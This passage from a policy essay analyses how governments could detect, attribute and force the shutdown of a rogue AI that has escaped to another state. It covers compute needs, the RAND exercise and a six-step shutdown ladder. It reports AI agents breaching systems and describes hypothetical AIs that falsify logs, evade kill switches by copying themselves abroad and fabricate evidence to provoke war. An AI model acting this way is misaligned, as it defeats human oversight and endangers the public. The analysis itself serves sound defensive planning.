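Gaining the compute to run those copies would take longer, and nobody has measured how long, because no AI is known to have done it on a large scale. A rough calculation at least shows what it would need. Suppose that each copy runs on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and that renting a chip costs $3 an hour:

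16 × $3 × 24 = $1,152 a day for each copy

Running a thousand copies of the AI would cost about $1.15 million a day, or $30 million over 26 days. The $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korea stole in 2025 would pay for them for more than three years, so a skilled thief might not run out of money. Finding enough chips would be harder. A thousand copies would need 16,000 chips, drawing around 11 megawatts before cooling, and cloud companies would have many chances to notice such a customer. The AI could hijack machines instead of renting them, but most ordinary computers lack the memory and fast connections a large model needs.

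The number of copies is also a poor measure of the danger, because one copy on 16 chips can run many agents at once and a stored copy without chips cannot run any.

The third speed is the improvement of AI itself. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI systems was doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. A doubling therefore takes about 110 days, and the 26 days between September 11 and the bombing of Afghanistan would be about a quarter of one:

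26 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.24 of a doubling, and 2^0.24 ≈ 1.18

At that rate, the best AI systems would handle tasks about 18 percent longer by the time the bombing began. Task length would have grown almost sixfold during the nearly nine months that the CIA spent studying bin Laden's compound. Libya's seven years and four months would cover about 24 doublings, multiplying task length by more than 16 million. The trend can't be trusted that far ahead, but a government that starts a seven-year sanctions campaign against a state hosting an AI can't assume that the AI, or the government's tools for finding it, will stay the same.

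METR's trend compares successive models that companies have trained at great expense. To improve, an escaped model would have to retrain itself, build better tools or steal a newer model. The tasks are also mostly software work, so performance on them is weak evidence of how well an AI could hide or how much harm it could do. Defenders will be using better models too.

#### Agents that never stop

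How much a delay matters also depends on what the AI is trying to do. *Sovereign Agents*, a paper by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is about agents that never stop. Euronews reported on it in *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026). An AI-written blog post, Hermes's *Guilty On Two Counts* (2026), summarises the paper's main distinction as between a "persistent" agent, which operates outside human control but pursues a fixed goal that it can finish, and a "sovereign" agent, which pursues its own survival indefinitely.

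Hayum and his co-authors list seven capabilities. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it has the first two, which are keeping itself hosted and changing its own goals. The other five are acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. They write that if sovereign agents "are not already possible, they will be soon", but they classify the break-ins of summer 2026 as the work of persistent agents, according to Hermes.

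The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents supports this view. *On the Loose*, an essay in the Hyperdimensional newsletter, points out that the weights stayed on OpenAI's own machines throughout. The agents did not copy themselves or look for other compute, so as a last resort somebody could have unplugged the machines. Waiting a month to stop agents like these might allow another month of break-ins, while the same delay with a sovereign agent could let it spread to several more countries.

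### Detecting the AI

A government usually learns of an embassy bombing within minutes, but an AI can break into a computer system without the system's owner noticing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach was an accident involving a company in a friendly country, with little reason to protect the agent. A government benefiting from a rogue AI might never tell the victim.

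The delay of about three months was longer than the time between an attack and the use of force in 1998, 2001 or 2025. If a government needed 90 days to learn of a rogue AI and then 13 days to strike, halving the time to detection would save 45 days, compared with less than a week from halving the time to strike.

Reporting deadlines would be an easy way to save some of that time, provided the company itself has noticed the incident. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Lieu, describes an American proposal under which a federal department would learn of an incident within seven days. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress. A duty to tell the American government would not by itself have informed the Australian government, so governments that expect to act together would also need to promise each other prompt warnings.

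An AI might also falsify the evidence its operators rely on, so signs from outside the company matter too, such as unexplained demand for chips, payments to unfamiliar cloud customers or a cluster's unusual power use. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes monitoring for loss of control with the "indications and warning" method of intelligence agencies, which agree in advance on which signs to watch for. This should work best if control slips gradually, and would help less with an AI that behaved well until it escaped.

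### Identifying the source

After detecting an attack, investigators have to establish that an AI carried it out, whose AI it is, and where it is running. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, part of its *Infinite Potential* series, shows how much the response depends on establishing that an AI was responsible.

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and each run lasted about two hours. Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. Across the four runs, current or former government officials and their staff filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

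In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

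The players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and they wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, particularly in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before it spread further. They saw the responses to China and to a rogue AI as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close help. Wrongly blaming China could therefore turn the most useful partner into an enemy.

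Some steps made sense whoever was responsible. The players identified three such "no-regret" options:

- hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

A government could take these steps while it was still investigating.

RAND's scenario did not include a state sheltering the AI, so it can't show how officials would deal with one. It also identified the culprit after a week, whereas the Lockerbie investigators needed almost three years to identify theirs. All the runs simulated the American government, so no player had to decide as a Chinese official whether to believe Washington. If the AI were running in China and officials there tolerated it, the United States would need to pressure China and cooperate with it at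 the same time, and the players had found those two approaches incompatible.

An even worse mistake would be to get drawn into a "catalytic" nuclear war, an old term for a war between two nuclear states that a third party deliberately sets off for its own benefit. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda extends the idea to an AI that acts for itself. The AI would not need nuclear weapons if it could make one government's attack look like another's. This danger gives governments a reason to hold back on threats until the evidence is good, even though every day of waiting gives the AI more time.

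Governments could shorten this stage by keeping a team ready to analyse an unfamiliar AI. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a way to capture and study the attacking model and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. But many pointed out that most of the expertise is in private companies. Contracts, security clearances and legal permission to share data take months to arrange, so governments need to settle them before an attack. Companies could also give investigators samples of their models' behaviour to compare with that of a suspect model.

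### Agreeing on a response

The Azhar listing took about ten years because one permanent member of the Security Council protected Pakistan. But the Council can move quickly once its main members have settled their differences. In August 1998 it endorsed the plan for a Lockerbie trial in the Netherlands three days after the United States and Britain announced it.

An AI case could divide governments even if none of them liked the AI. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, after the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, other countries worried less about the model's dangerous abilities than about Washington's power to switch off a system they might depend on. The incident strengthened their case for building their own AI. A government with that worry might see an American demand to shut down a data centre as another attempt at control. Stanford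 FSI suggests that this could change if powerful models spread and start causing serious harm across borders, because more governments would then have a direct interest in stopping them; by then, there might be many more systems to stop.

Officials will also disagree about whether an AI has escaped. Sourbut distinguishes four kinds of rogue activity: breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of a test environment, escaping fully, and infiltrating an organisation as an insider. Grouping them can cause people to overreact to one and underreact to another. Governments could agree in advance, for example, that a break-in must be reported and that a copy running on machines outside its developer's control must be isolated immediately.

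They could also agree on what evidence would be enough and on a joint team to examine it. CNAS proposes a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, in which Microsoft, internet companies and independent researchers worked together against a computer worm in 2009, according to Hermes. Such a group can block addresses and close accounts without waiting for diplomats. It has no authority over a government that refuses to cooperate, but it could give other governments technical findings that did not come from a single intelligence agency.

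The players in all four of RAND's runs thought that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and that a back channel would help if officials opened it before a crisis. The people using it would already know each other and could compare evidence before either government made a public accusation. In one run, the players pointed out that the AI might have compromised the world's telecommunications, so governments would need a secure alternative.

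### Making the demand

Governments can usually draft a demand quickly. The State Department had a draft ultimatum to the Taliban three days after September 11. But a demand written in a crisis can be too broad to satisfy, as Bush's demand to the Taliban was.

Governments could prepare a standard demand for states that shelter an AI, with blanks for the addresses of the machines running it. In it, they would ask the host state to disconnect those machines, preserve the logs and name an official whom foreign engineers could call at any hour. They would also state which penalties would end, and when.

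The deadline is harder to choose because a host can disconnect a building within hours, but its own engineers may need days to check whether the accusation is true. A single deadline would either give the AI days to spread or leave a cautious government too little time to examine the evidence. Two deadlines would work better. The host would have a few hours to disconnect the machines, which it could reverse if the accusation is wrong, and several days to shut down the AI permanently.

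### Switching it off

A host government that agrees to act may still be slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, an October 2026 Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI in the United States.

In the main scenario, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the AI gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

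Colgan and colleagues set out a ladder of six responses and explain why each might fail:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or user company | The AI hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
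| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet companies | Someone misses a connection; the legal powers are untested |
| Cut the grid power | Utility or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses compute abroad |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise measure and does the most collateral damage. If the companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. They also point out that in two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after the centres lost their grid connection. An order to the electricity company alone might have no immediate effect on the AI.

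A capable AI might cause several steps to fail at once. It could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues add that a shutdown is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue the order.

The paper covers only American law, and other governments may have broader emergency powers. An authoritarian host could probably send police to a data centre within hours, while a democratic one might face an injunction from the building's other customers. A host reluctant to comply with an American ultimatum could also cite the paper to make the awkward point that the United States could not lawfully do at home what it was asking the host to do by the next morning.

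Governments could shorten this stage by passing laws that allow a brief emergency disconnection, with a court hearing soon afterwards and compensation if the order was a mistake. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. Someone has to know which switches to turn, which generators will start and which hospitals depend on the building. Regular drills would reveal much of this.

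Companies can act sooner than governments. OpenAI overhauled its emergency response after the Hugging Face attack and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The American "kill switch" proposal that DW describes would have companies disable or throttle the processes that a rogue agent relies on. These measures could stop an AI in minutes while it is still on the company's machines. They would do little against a copy in another country, so governments would then have to turn to the country hosting it.

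### Is coercion too slow?

The argument that this process is too slow is that its stages follow one another, while an AI can copy itself during all of them. If detection takes three months, the AI may have reached several countries before any government drafts a demand. Each new host could then ask for its own evidence, consult its own lawyers and bargain over its own reward. Even if the first host complied in a week, the second might have had the AI for months by then. The players in RAND's exercise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so widely.

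This argument is especially strong against sanctions, because the past cases in the table give little reason to expect that a determined government would give way before an AI could move. Force is faster, but the governments that struck within weeks in 1998, 2001 and 2025 did not get the host states to comply. A strike might also anger other host states whose help the coercing state needs against the remaining copies of the AI.

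But the 13 minutes needed to copy a file are a poor guide to how fast an AI could become powerful, because every running copy needs chips, and the largest clusters are few enough for governments to watch. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, an online essay, argues that a dangerous rogue AI may have weaknesses that people can exploit, partly because current systems need so much compute and data and are weak at long-term planning. The point about planning looks less secure now that METR has found AI systems completing much longer tasks, but the need for compute remains. Coercion that kept an AI out of large data centres would be worthwhile even if some stored copies survived.

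Past delays also had causes that need not recur. Libya spent years disputing where the trial would be held and seeking assurances about its government's safety. A host asked to disconnect a building has no trial to arrange and can start at once. A small state that depends on foreign chips and has no powerful protector might decide in days. A nuclear power that regards the AI as a military asset could hold out as long as the Taliban did, and would be far better protected.

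Coercion would be fastest if it kept states from hosting a rogue AI in the first place. Governments could announce now that any state which knowingly lets one run on its territory will lose access to new chips, foreign cloud services and large banks. Deterring a state from hosting a rogue AI is easier than compelling it to stop. The announcement would also give data-centre owners a reason to check their customers before a crisis.

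Such a threat would not deter a host that did not know the AI was there, and a host that found out might keep quiet for fear of punishment. Promising help instead of penalties to any government that reports an AI promptly would reduce that problem. Credibility is also a problem. The United States warned the Taliban before September 2001 that it would hold them responsible for attacks, and al-Qaeda attacked anyway. India announced that it would respond to any act of terror with strikes, but it did not strike after the Red Fort bombing.

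Agreeing on a threat in advance saves time mainly because governments have less to decide in a crisis, but that is dangerous if the evidence is wrong. The United States bombed the al-Shifa factory 13 days after the embassy attacks based on one doubtful soil sample, and an AI trying to start a war could fabricate much more convincing evidence. Governments could limit this risk by making only reversible penalties automatic. They could suspend cloud accounts and chip shipments within hours, since they can restore both after a mistake, but a missile strike should still require someone to examine the evidence and decide.
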